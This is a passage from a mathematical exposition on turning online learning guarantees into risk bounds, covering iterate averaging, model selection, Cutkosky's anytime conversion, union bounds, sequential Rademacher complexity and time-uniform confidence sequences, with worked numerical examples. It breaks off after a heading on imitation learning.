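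$$R(\bar h) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R(h_{t-1}).$$

Suppose two forecasters give rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and it rains. Their squared losses are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, whereas their average forecast of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36. The difference is 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts. This equality always holds for squared loss, so averaging helps most when the iterates' predictions differ most.

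The averaged predictor is not chosen at random, so its risk is at most the average online loss plus the usual margin, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, identifies this as the advantage of averaging over choosing a random iterate. Choosing a random iterate, however, does not require convexity.

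For a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same predictions as averaging the outputs, so the trainer only has to keep a running average of the weights. This can fail for neural networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by two weights, $u$ and $v$, to output $uvx$, and the correct output is $x$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give the correct output, but their average is $(0, 0)$, which always gives zero. Averaging the outputs of the two networks gives $x$.

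Jensen's inequality applies only if the risk is convex in the quantity being averaged. A neural network's loss can be convex in its output without being convex in its weights. Averaged weights may still perform well, but the online losses do not guarantee this. Jensen's inequality does apply to averaged outputs when the loss is convex in the output, but each prediction then requires running every stored network.

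Capping the loss can also destroy convexity. Suppose the log loss, $-\ln p$ for a model that gives the correct answer probability $p$, is capped at 4. If one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0 and another gives it 0.0366, their capped losses are 4 and 3.31, which average 3.65. Averaging their predictions gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0183, for a loss of 4. This is higher than the average of the two losses, so the bound does not carry over to the averaged model. If the trainer instead adjusts each model's probabilities so that none falls below $e^{-4}$, the log loss never exceeds 4, so it needs no cap and remains convex.

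When the models output class labels, a majority vote can replace the average. For two classes, the vote is wrong only on inputs where at least half of the models are wrong, so its risk is at most twice the average risk, or 0.264 for the classifier above. Markov's inequality gave the same bound for a single draw, but with 45% confidence instead of 95%. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) traces voting over iterates to Freund and Schapire's voted perceptron of 1998, which also performed well in practice.

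### Selecting a model on later examples

The best iterate has a risk no higher than the average risk of the iterates, whether or not the loss is convex. The difficulty is finding it. Orabona suggests training on half the examples and testing every resulting iterate on the other half, much as Littlestone did. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid a separate test set by testing each iterate on the examples that came after it. The model $h_t$ depends only on the first $t$ examples, so the remaining $n-t$ can be used to test it.

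Let $L_t$ be the average loss of $h_t$ on those $n-t$ examples. The method chooses the iterate that minimises $L_t + c_t$, with the penalty

$$c_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n(n+1)/\delta)}{2(n-t)}}.$$

The penalty is larger for later models because fewer examples remain to test them. Their Theorem 3 bounds the risk of the chosen model $\hat h$, and the proof has four steps.

1. Once the first $t$ examples have fixed $h_t$, Hoeffding's ordinary inequality applies to the rest. The probability that $L_t$ falls short of $R(h_t)$ by $c_t$ or more is at most $\delta/(2n(n+1))$, and the same holds for an overshoot.
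2. The choice of $\hat h$ depends on all the examples, so the proof needs these estimates to hold for every round at once. This is where a union bound over rounds enters. It counts $n$ possible underestimates and, rather wastefully, $n^2$ possible overestimates, for a total failure probability of at most $\delta/2$.
3. If no estimate fails, then for every $t$ the risk of $\hat h$ is at most its penalised loss, which is at most $L_t + c_t$, which is at most $R(h_t) + 2c_t$.
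4. The smallest of the values $R(h_t) + 2c_t$ is at most their average. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, with the other $\delta/2$, bounds the average risk by the average online loss. The average of the penalties is at most twice the penalty for $h_0$, because $\sum_{k=1}^n 1/\sqrt{k} \le 2\sqrt{n}$.

After some rounding up, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(\hat h) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) + 6\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(n+1)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

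For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.2155. The classifier's bound becomes 0.3355, two and a half times the bound on its average risk.

Much of this margin comes from how the proof simplifies its terms. The margin would be 0.160 without the final rounding. Counting each overestimate only once and using the narrower Hoeffding–Azuma margin reduces it to 0.118 and the classifier's bound to 0.238.

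Orabona's simple split, with 5,000 training rounds and 5,000 test examples, gives a margin of 0.089 at the same confidence. This margin is added to the average loss over the first half, which is usually higher than the average over all rounds. If 900 of the 1,200 mistakes fell in the first half, that average is 0.18 and the bound is 0.269. This is better than the bound with the published constant, but not the one with the tightened constant.

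The penalties also limit which models the method can choose. In this example the penalty is 0.047 for $h_{5000}$, 0.105 for $h_{9000}$ and 0.332 for $h_{9900}$. To be chosen over $h_{5000}$, $h_{9900}$ would need a test loss 0.285 lower. The last iterate has a penalty of 3.3, so it can never be chosen. The method therefore tends to pass over models from the end of the run, which are often the best.

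Testing every iterate on all later examples also takes a lot of computation, about 50 million evaluations for a run of 10,000 rounds, and the trainer must store all the models. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile point out that a single sweep through the data is enough for standard kernel algorithms. They also replace the penalty with one that shrinks when the observed losses are small.

If neighbouring examples depend on one another, the first examples after round $t$ are not independent of $h_t$. *Three rates of convergence or separation via U-statistics in a dependent framework* (2021) handles this by leaving a gap between the examples a model learned from and those used to test it. It also extends the method to losses defined on pairs of examples, as in ranking.

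### Using the last model

Most people keep the final model, $h_n$. No general guarantee supports this choice, because a learner can ruin $h_n$ in its last update without changing any recorded loss. Ruining $h_{n-1}$ as well, the last model whose loss is recorded, would raise the average loss by at most $1/n$, or 0.0001 in a run of 10,000 rounds. A bound for all learning algorithms must also hold for this one, so the average online loss alone cannot bound the risk of the final model. A corrupted final batch could have the same effect by accident.

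The simplest remedy is to stop updating the model for the last $w$ rounds but keep recording its losses. Every iterate in that window is then the same model, so the bound on the window's average risk also bounds that model's risk. With $w = 1{,}000$, the margin is 0.0387. The model never learns from those 1,000 examples, as with a conventional test set.

A weaker form of the same guarantee holds when the model changes slowly during training. If no update changes the loss on any example by more than $\kappa$, the final model's risk exceeds the average risk of the last $w$ iterates by at most $\kappa(w+1)/2$. For $\kappa = 0.00001$ and $w = 1{,}000$, this is 0.005. One can calculate a suitable $\kappa$ for a linear model with bounded inputs and small steps. This is rarely possible for a deep network, because a small change in the weights can change some outputs a lot.

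Strong assumptions about the learner can also replace the archive of old models. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) recalls a result of Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy for learners that change their model only after a mistake and make at most $M$ mistakes in total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a single model trained with such a learner has a risk of at most

$$\frac{2}{n-2M}\left(M\ln 4 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

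With $M = 50$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.0146. A fixed limit on mistakes is realistic only when some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, so the result does not help with noisy labels.

### Taking gradients at the running average

For convex problems, one can change the training procedure so that the last model has a guarantee of its own. In the usual method, an online learner proposes parameter vectors $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, and the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at each of them and averages the vectors at the end. Cutkosky (2019), in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, keeps the running average

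$$\bar w_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^t w_i$$

and computes the gradient $g_t$ there instead. The learner receives this gradient and proposes $w_{t+1}$ as before. The averages are now the models that training actually evaluates, and the last of them is the output.

The proof is short. The definition of the average gives $\bar w_t - w_t = (t-1)(\bar w_{t-1} - \bar w_t)$. Let $w^*$ be the best parameter vector. Since the risk $R$ is convex, in expectation

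$$R(\bar w_t) - R(w^*) \le \langle g_t, \bar w_t - w^*\rangle = \langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle + (t-1)\langle g_t, \bar w_{t-1} - \bar w_t\rangle.$$

Convexity also limits the last inner product to $R(\bar w_{t-1}) - R(\bar w_t)$. Rearranging gives

$$t\,R(\bar w_t) - (t-1)\,R(\bar w_{t-1}) - R(w^*) \le \langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle.$$

When one adds these inequalities over all rounds, the intermediate risks cancel, and

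$$\mathbb{E}[R(\bar w_n)] - R(w^*) \le \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^n \langle g_t, w_t - w^*\rangle\right].$$

The sum on the right is the learner's regret on the linear losses defined by the gradients. The same argument works at any earlier round, so Cutkosky calls the conversion *anytime*. A trainer who stops at round 6,000 has a model with the guarantee for 6,000 rounds.

Cutkosky's high-probability version uses the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality. If the parameter region has diameter $B$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the bound adds $2BG\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ to the average regret. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is $0.038\,BG$. Ordinary online gradient descent with a suitable step size has an average regret of at most $0.01\,BG$, so the last model's risk is within $0.048\,BG$ of the best model's risk. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one limits the difference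 between the two risks, so bounding the last model's risk itself requires knowing how good the best model is.

The running average also changes slowly, moving by at most $B/t$ at round $t$, so on a smooth loss surface the next gradient will be close to the last one. *Optimistic* online algorithms use this by updating on a guess of the next gradient. With exact gradients of a smooth convex function over a bounded region, the error of Cutkosky's combination shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$ instead of $n^{-1}$. Later work used other guesses to reach $n^{-2}$, the best possible rate.

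*Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) moves the guess from the learner into the conversion. Its method computes the gradient at an average that uses the latest proposal in place of the next one. The learner therefore has the gradient before it chooses its next point, so plain online gradient descent reaches the $n^{-2}$ rate. With certain settings, the method follows the same path as Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method. Another version does not need to know in advance how smooth the function is and computes only one gradient per round.

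These faster rates matter less when each gradient comes from a random example. Cutkosky's accelerated bound then has two parts, one proportional to $1/n^2$ and one to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients. After $n = 10{,}000$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first part is $10^{-8}$ and the second is $\sigma/100$, so the second makes up nearly all of the bound unless $\sigma$ is tiny.

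## Comparing with the best model in a class and counting the union bounds

A bound on a model's risk does not show whether training went well, because that depends on how low the risk could have been. A risk of 12% is close to the best possible if noisy labels give every model an error rate of at least 11%, but it means training has failed if another model of the same type has a risk of 2%. The *excess risk* of a model is its risk minus the lowest risk in a class $\mathcal{G}$. A learner with small regret also has small excess risk, but proving this can require many more applications of the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality than proving the basic bound.

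### From regret to excess risk

By the definition of regret,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \ell(g, Z_t) + \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n}.$$

Suppose the classifier makes 1,200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and the best model in the class makes 1,050 on the same examples. The regret is 150, and the equation becomes $0.12 = 0.105 + 0.015$.

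Now suppose the examples come independently from one distribution $D$, and let $g^*$ be the model in $\mathcal{G}$ with the lowest risk. This model is unknown, but $D$ determines it before the first example arrives. The proof has three steps.

1. The basic inequality, with failure probability $\delta/2$, bounds the average risk of the iterates by the average online loss plus $b\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.
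2. The average online loss is at most the average loss of $g^*$ plus $\text{Regret}_n/n$, because the smallest total loss in the class is at most the total loss of $g^*$.
3. Since $g^*$ does not depend on the data, the gaps $\ell(g^*, Z_t) - R(g^*)$ are martingale differences too. With the other $\delta/2$, the average loss of $g^*$ is at most $R(g^*)$ plus the same margin.

Together, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

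$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R(h_{t-1}) \le R(g^*) + \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the classifier at $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.0272, so the average risk of the iterates is within 0.042 of the lowest risk in the class.

The proof counts only two events, even if the class is infinite, because it makes no claim about the risk of the model with the lowest loss on the data. That model appears only in step 2, where its loss is compared with that of $g^*$. Bounding its risk would need a union bound over the class. For example, if 1,000 models guess 100 coin flips at random, the best will typically make only about 34 mistakes. Adding the single-model margin of 0.122 to its error rate would put its risk below 0.47, but its true risk is one half.

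Orabona proves the theorem with the same two martingales but a margin twice as large, 0.0543 here, because that proof uses the wider interval for each gap. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) has the same larger constant in a version for convex losses, where the output is the average of the iterates. One can also merge the two martingales by using the difference $\ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) - \ell(g^*, Z_t)$, which lies between $-b$ and $b$. This leaves a single event and slightly reduces the theorem's margin, to $b\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, or 0.0245.

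Orabona's version also allows the regret bound to differ between comparators. In linear prediction, for example, the bound is usually larger for comparators with large weights. The theorem then uses the model with the lowest sum of risk and per-round regret bound. This model is still fixed before the run, because the regret bound does not depend on the data.

The size of the class still matters because it affects the regret. Exponential weights, a standard algorithm for $N$ models, averages their predictions and gives less weight to models with high past losses. For convex losses, its regret is at most $b\sqrt{n\ln(N)/2}$. With 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and $b = 1$, this bound is about 186, or 0.0186 per round.

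If a guarantee that holds on average over runs is enough, both margins disappear. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* restates the classical result that the random iterate's expected excess risk is at most the expected regret divided by $n$. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, convert regret to risk in a setting where the learner faces a sequence of tasks and seeks a good starting point for the next one. They compare the learner with the best parameters for each task and average the regret over tasks. Adding tasks cannot drive this average to zero, because each task has its own comparator. Their bound is small when the best parameters for different tasks are close together.

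### When the best comparator is random

The third step can fail when earlier rounds influence later data. The natural comparator is then the model $g$ with the lowest average risk over the run, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t R_t(g)$. Since the distributions $D_t$ depend on earlier rounds, the best model can also vary from run to run.

An example class has $2^{100}$ models, one for each way of answering 100 yes-or-no questions. The learner gets these questions in the first 100 rounds, and a fair coin flip determines each correct answer, so every model has a risk of 1/2 in each of these rounds. Exactly one model gets all 100 wrong. In the next 101 rounds, the learner sees only examples that this model gets right and every other model gets wrong. The learner identifies this model from the history and copies it.

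The unlucky model has an average risk of $50/201 \approx 0.249$, the lowest in the class. Its average loss is $100/201 \approx 0.498$, which is also the lowest, since every other model makes at least 101 mistakes. The learner makes about 50 mistakes, all in the first 100 rounds, so its average loss and average risk are both about 0.249. Its regret is therefore about $-50$. The formula for a fixed comparator would put the learner's average risk at no more than

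$$0.249 - 0.249 + 0.192 = 0.192,$$

which is false. Knowing which model is best reveals how the first 100 coins fell, so its losses in those rounds no longer average out to its risk.

A comparator chosen before the run, such as last year's model or the human expert the learner imitates, avoids this problem no matter how the data change. The best model in the class is also fixed in advance if the distributions follow a schedule that earlier rounds cannot affect, such as the seasons. The two-event bound then holds with the average of $R_t(g^*)$ in place of $R(g^*)$. Otherwise, comparing the learner with the best model requires a bound that holds for every comparator at once.

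### Paying for every comparator at once

For any single model $g$ chosen in advance, the gaps $\ell(g, Z_t) - R_t(g)$ are martingale differences even when the data depend on earlier iterates. If the class has $N$ models, we can therefore give each one a failure probability of $\delta/(2N)$ and keep $\delta/2$ for the learner. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g$ in the class satisfies

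$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R_t(h_{t-1}) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R_t(g) + \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This includes the best model, whichever it turns out to be. The union bound adds $\ln N$ under the last root. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the two margins add up to 0.0272 for one comparator, 0.0366 for 1,000 and 0.0432 for a million.

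The models need not have equal shares of the failure probability. Choose non-negative weights $P(g)$ that add up to 1 before seeing any data, and give model $g$ the share $\delta P(g)/2$. In the last margin $\ln(2N/\delta)$ then becomes

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(g)} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Suppose 20 models look promising and share half of the weight, while a million others share the rest. The last margin is 0.0192 for a promising model and 0.0302 for any other. Equal weights would give 0.0296 for every model, so favouring the 20 widens the margin for the others only slightly. The class can now also be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. A common choice is $P(g) = 2^{-k}$ for a model that takes $k$ bits to describe in a code fixed beforehand. Bounds for compressed language models penalise model size in this way.

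A class with continuous parameters needs another step, because one cannot list its members. A *cover* is a finite set of models such that every model in the class has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of some member's loss, on every example. The union bound applies to the cover, and moving from a model to its neighbour in the cover and back adds $2\varepsilon$ to the margin.

For example, suppose the models have ten parameters between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss never changes by more than the largest change in a parameter. A grid with $1/\varepsilon$ points per parameter is then a cover of size $\varepsilon^{-10}$. With 10,000 rounds, the margin for the comparators, including the $2\varepsilon$, is 0.070 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 0.062 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.069 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The margin is larger at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ because the grid approximates the models less closely,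 and at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ because the union bound includes more points.

Covers can also handle many loss functions at once. A weather service issues one forecast to farmers, airlines and event organisers, who lose different amounts from the same mistake. *Omniprediction* asks for one predictor that does well under all their losses. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) obtains such a predictor by online-to-batch conversion. The predictor is a uniform mixture of the iterates. The proof covers an infinite family of losses to within $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples, so the approximation error shrinks as fast as the usual margin.

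The extra error can be small even for a very large family of losses. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) consider all bounded losses under which reporting the true probability is optimal, and compare the predictor with every model in a class of finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. The error shrinks as $\sqrt{\text{VC}/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for one loss. Their method also replaces the random mixture with a single deterministic predictor.

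### What sequential Rademacher complexity replaces

For independent data, a cover only has to match the models on the examples that actually occur. When the data depend on the past, it has to work along every path the run might take. *Sequential Rademacher complexity* measures the size of a class in this setting and replaces $\ln N$ when counting models is impossible or wasteful. It is defined as

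$$\sup_{\mathbf{z}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{t=1}^n \epsilon_t\, \ell\big(g, z_t(\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_{t-1})\big)\right],$$

where each $\epsilon_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin toss. An opponent chooses each example after seeing the earlier tosses, and the complexity is large if some model's losses can still follow the signs closely. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities*, recall that the largest total gap between loss and risk over the class has an expected value of at most twice this complexity. For $N$ models the complexity is at most $b\sqrt{2n\ln N}$, so it leads to the same kind of margin as the union bound.

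Letting the opponent see earlier answers before choosing the next input can make a large difference. For example, suppose each rule answers "yes" when a number between 0 and 1 is above its threshold, and fair coins decide the correct answers. If 100 numbers are drawn independently in advance, the rules can produce only 101 different patterns of answers on them, so a union bound has only 101 cases to cover. But a program that sees the earlier answers can always choose the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that have been wrong in every round so far. However the coin lands, half of that interval is wrong again. After 100 rounds some thresholds have made 100 mistakes, although every threshold had a risk of 1/2 in every round. The same happens for any number of rounds $n$, so no margin that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows can cover all thresholds.

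Most real data fall between independent draws and the choices of a hostile opponent. In *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) define a version of the complexity for a given data process. For independent data it equals the classical Rademacher complexity, and it never exceeds the worst-case value. They also show that adding a little random noise to the opponent's inputs makes rules like these thresholds learnable again.

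A class also passes this test if some learner can guarantee small regret on any data. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) reports that, for absolute or zero-one loss, the best guaranteed regret equals the worst-case sequential complexity up to a factor of 2. Bounding all comparators at once therefore adds an error of roughly the same size as the regret such a learner may incur anyway. Small regret on one particular run does not guarantee that the class passes. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) shows that this complexity is also the right measure for high-probability statements.

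A regret inequality can even take the place of the union bound. Rakhlin and Sridharan illustrate this with comparators that are vectors $f$ of length at most 1. Let $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ be martingale differences that are also vectors of length at most 1. The largest value of $\sum_t \langle f, V_t\rangle$ over all $f$ is the length of $\sum_t V_t$. Online gradient descent on these vectors produces points $y_t$ that depend only on the past, and its regret is at most $\sqrt{n}$ on every sequence. Hence

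$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^n V_t\Big\| \le \sqrt{n} + \sum_{t=1}^n \langle y_t, V_t\rangle.$$

The sum on the right is a single ordinary martingale, so applying the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality once covers every comparator. For 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the average of the vectors has length at most 0.0345 in any number of dimensions. A simple cover in 1,000 dimensions gives a bound of 1.14, which is useless because the average cannot be longer than 1.

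### Rounds, groups and label classes

A union bound counts the statements that must all hold at once, and these may concern rounds as well as models. The number of statements therefore depends on what is claimed. A bound on the average risk of the iterates needs no union over rounds, but separate estimates of their risks do need one if an algorithm acts on each estimate, for example by releasing any model that appears good enough. The penalised selection of an iterate described earlier needs a union over rounds for the same reason.

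The same applies to groups of people and to *label classes*, the sets of examples that share a correct answer. Bounding the overall error rate doesn't require a union bound over classes, but guaranteeing a low error rate for every class does, because the guarantee fails if any class has a misleadingly low loss.

With 1,000 rounds and 10 label classes, a separate risk estimate for each class in each round makes 10,000 estimates. At $\delta = 0.05$, each estimate gets a failure probability of 0.000005. The logarithm rises from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$, and its square root roughly doubles. If each estimate uses 100 independent examples and losses lie between 0 and 1, the margin grows from 0.122 to 0.247. Restoring the original margin would require about 407 examples for each estimate.

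The number of examples behind each statement often matters more than the logarithm. If the claim is only about the average loss of each class over the whole run, there are 10 statements and each rests on 100,000 examples. The margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{200{,}000}} \approx 0.005,$$

about one fiftieth of the margin for separate rounds. It is therefore worth asking whether a proof really needs accurate estimates in every round, or whether an average would do.

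When examples from different groups arrive mixed together but are independent draws from one distribution, we can treat each example's group as given in advance, and the number of examples in a group, $n_k$, goes under the root as usual. We cannot do this if earlier losses influence which groups appear later. For example, a tutor who stops setting algebra exercises after a few good answers creates a small algebra group with misleadingly low losses. In such cases, the bound must hold for every possible value of $n_k$, using either a union bound over these values or a bound that holds at all times.

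### A worked case with groups and rounds

*Minimax excess risk optimisation* looks for one model that does well on each of several distributions, such as patients at different hospitals, by minimising the largest excess risk across them. Using excess risk prevents a hospital with very noisy records from dominating the result just because no model can do well there. But computing the excess risk requires the lowest achievable risk for each distribution, which is unknown.

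Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, train a separate reference model for each of $K$ groups alongside the shared model. In each round, the algorithm draws one example from every group and compares the shared model's loss on it with the loss of that group's reference model. It then shifts weight towards groups where the shared model's loss is much higher. The difference in losses is a biased measure of the shared model's performance, because the reference model is not yet the best one for its group.

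To control the bias, the proof needs every reference model to be good in every round. It gives group $i$ in round $t$ a failure probability of $\delta/(2Kt^2)$. The sum over all groups and all rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} K\,\frac{\delta}{2Kt^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{12}\,\delta \approx 0.82\,\delta,$$

so the statements hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$ however long the run lasts. The logarithm in the bound becomes $\ln(2Kt^2/\delta)$. For 10 groups at round 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 19.8.

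Zhang and colleagues also give a two-stage method with a fixed number of examples for each group. It finishes training the reference models before it trains the shared model, so the proof requires each reference model to be good only once. The union bound therefore covers only the $K$ groups, and the logarithm is $\ln(K/\delta)$, or 5.3. Having a usable model at any round increases the square root of this logarithm by a factor of about 1.9, and the changing step size adds other logarithmic factors.

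The same work uses both fixed and random comparators. The best model for a single group is fixed by that group's distribution, so one martingale is enough for each group and round. The later analysis of the shared model takes a maximum over all possible models and group weights, and the maximising model depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a "ghost iterate", an imaginary second learner that runs on the noise in the gradients. Its regret inequality covers all comparators at once, much as gradient descent's did for vectors. This second analysis adds another $\delta$ to the failure probability, so the final guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

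### Stopping early and runs with no fixed end

If a trainer decides when to stop by watching the bound, the bound must hold at every round where the run might stop. The simplest method assigns round $t$ a failure probability of $\delta/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities sum to $\delta$ over an endless run, since $\frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac{1}{t} - \frac{1}{t+1}$. At round 10,000 the logarithm is 21.4, and the margin is 0.0327 instead of 0.0122.

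This treats each round as a separate risk, although the running totals of neighbouring rounds are almost the same. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) objects that splitting the error among ever more tests leaves so little for each that the tests lose their power to detect anything. *Ville's inequality* avoids the split. If $L_t$ is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, then

$$\Pr(L_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

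*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes this as the version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times. As in the earlier betting game, a gambler who reaches $1/\delta$ can stop and keep the money.

The sceptic's money in that game, $M_t = \exp(sS_t - ts^2b^2/8)$, is such a supermartingale. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every round satisfies

$$S_t < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{s} + \frac{t\,s\,b^2}{8}.$$

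Choose $s$ to give the smallest margin at a planned length $n$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the usual margin for that length. The margin at any round $t$ is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n}{t}\right).$$

At $t = n$ this equals $\varepsilon$, so the trainer can check the bound after every round without weakening it at the planned end. With 10,000 rounds planned, stopping after 5,000 gives 0.0184, compared with 0.0245 from the earlier constant limit on the running total. Continuing to 20,000 rounds gives 0.0092.

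This bound never falls below $\varepsilon/2$, however long the run continues. To fix this, the sceptic can divide the starting money among many values of $s$. The total is still a non-negative supermartingale. If $s_k$ receives a share $w_k$, its bound has $\ln(1/(w_k\delta))$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, as in the weighted union over models. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) uses such a mixture, with geometrically spaced values, to decide when to stop training.

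Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a closed formula. They divide the run into stretches whose lengths grow geometrically, choose one $s$ for each stretch, and use a union bound over the stretches. Their framework estimates the average of the conditional means up to round $t$, which in training is the average risk of the iterates. For losses in $[0, b]$, the two-sided margin is

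$$0.85\,b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{t}}.$$

The table compares two-sided margins at 95% confidence for losses between 0 and 1. Only the first column requires fixing the number of rounds beforehand.

| Round | Fixed length | Single $s$, planned for 10,000 | Howard and colleagues | Shares $\delta/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0429 | 0.0747 | 0.0651 | 0.0936 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0136 | 0.0211 | 0.0333 |
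| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0069 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |

The single $s$ is best near the planned length, and the closed formula is safer when the length is unknown. Howard and colleagues recommend computing a mixture numerically instead of using the closed formula, unless simplicity is essential. Published constants vary a good deal. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) quotes a formula for differences between $-1$ and $1$ that gives 0.061 at round 10,000, although it bounds only one side.

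In the worked case with groups, the proof by Zhang and colleagues bounds a martingale with known ranges, so a time-uniform inequality would replace the $\ln t$ from their union over rounds with a much smaller iterated logarithm. The union over the $K$ groups would remain. They write that the $\ln t$ "seems unavoidable", which is true when each round gets its own share of the failure probability.

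A time-uniform bound allows any stopping rule, but it covers only the average risk of all the iterates up to the stopping point. The earlier limits on using the last model, or a window chosen after seeing the losses, still apply.

### Which claim needs which union

The values below use $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 rounds, 10 groups and, for finite classes, 1,000 models. For claims about a comparator, they include only the logarithm for the comparator's side.

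| Claim | Union over | Logarithm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk of the iterates | nothing | $\ln(1/\delta)$ | 3.0 |
| Excess risk over a comparator fixed in advance | learner and comparator | $\ln(2/\delta)$ | 3.7 |
| Excess risk over the best of $N$ models when data depend on the iterates | all $N$ models | $\ln(2N/\delta)$ | 10.6 |
| The same with weights $P(g)$ | models, by weight | $\ln(2/(\delta P(g)))$ | 7.4 if $P(g) = 1/40$ |
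| The same for an infinite class | members of a cover | $\ln(2N_\varepsilon/\delta)$ for a cover of size $N_\varepsilon$ | 72.8 for the ten-parameter grid with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
| Average loss of every group over the run | $K$ groups | $\ln(K/\delta)$ | 5.3 |
| Separate risk estimate in every round | $n$ rounds | $\ln(n/\delta)$ | 9.9 |
| Separate estimate for every group in every round | $nK$ pairs | $\ln(nK/\delta)$ | 12.2 |
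| Risk of the iterate with the best penalised test loss | rounds, as in the published proof | $\ln(2n(n+1)/\delta)$ | 17.5 |
| Average risk at any stopping time, by Ville's inequality with one $s$ | nothing | $\ln(1/\delta)$ | 3.0 |
| Average risk at every round of an endless run, by shares | all rounds | $\ln(t(t+1)/\delta)$ | 16.8 at round 1,000 |
| Every group at every round of an endless run, by shares | groups and all rounds | $\ln(2Kt^2/\delta)$ | 19.8 at round 1,000 |

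## When the model's own behaviour decides which data it sees

*Imitation learning* trains a model to copy an expert's decisions in a task with many steps, such as driving a lap of a circuit. The model is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Each action affects which situations come next, so the data change whenever the policy does. The basic inequality still holds, because it requires only that the history fixes the distribution of the next example. Deciding which policy to keep and what to compare it with is harder.

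Let a run of the task have $H$ steps. If policy $h$ makes every decision, the situations it meets over those steps follow its *self-induced distribution*, $d_h$. A user of the policy cares about its expected loss on that distribution,

$$\rho(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h}[\ell(h, s)].$$

In most of the examples below, the loss is 1 when the policy disagrees with the expert and 0 when it agrees, so $H\rho(h)$ is the expected number of mistakes per run.

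### Why training only on expert data can fail

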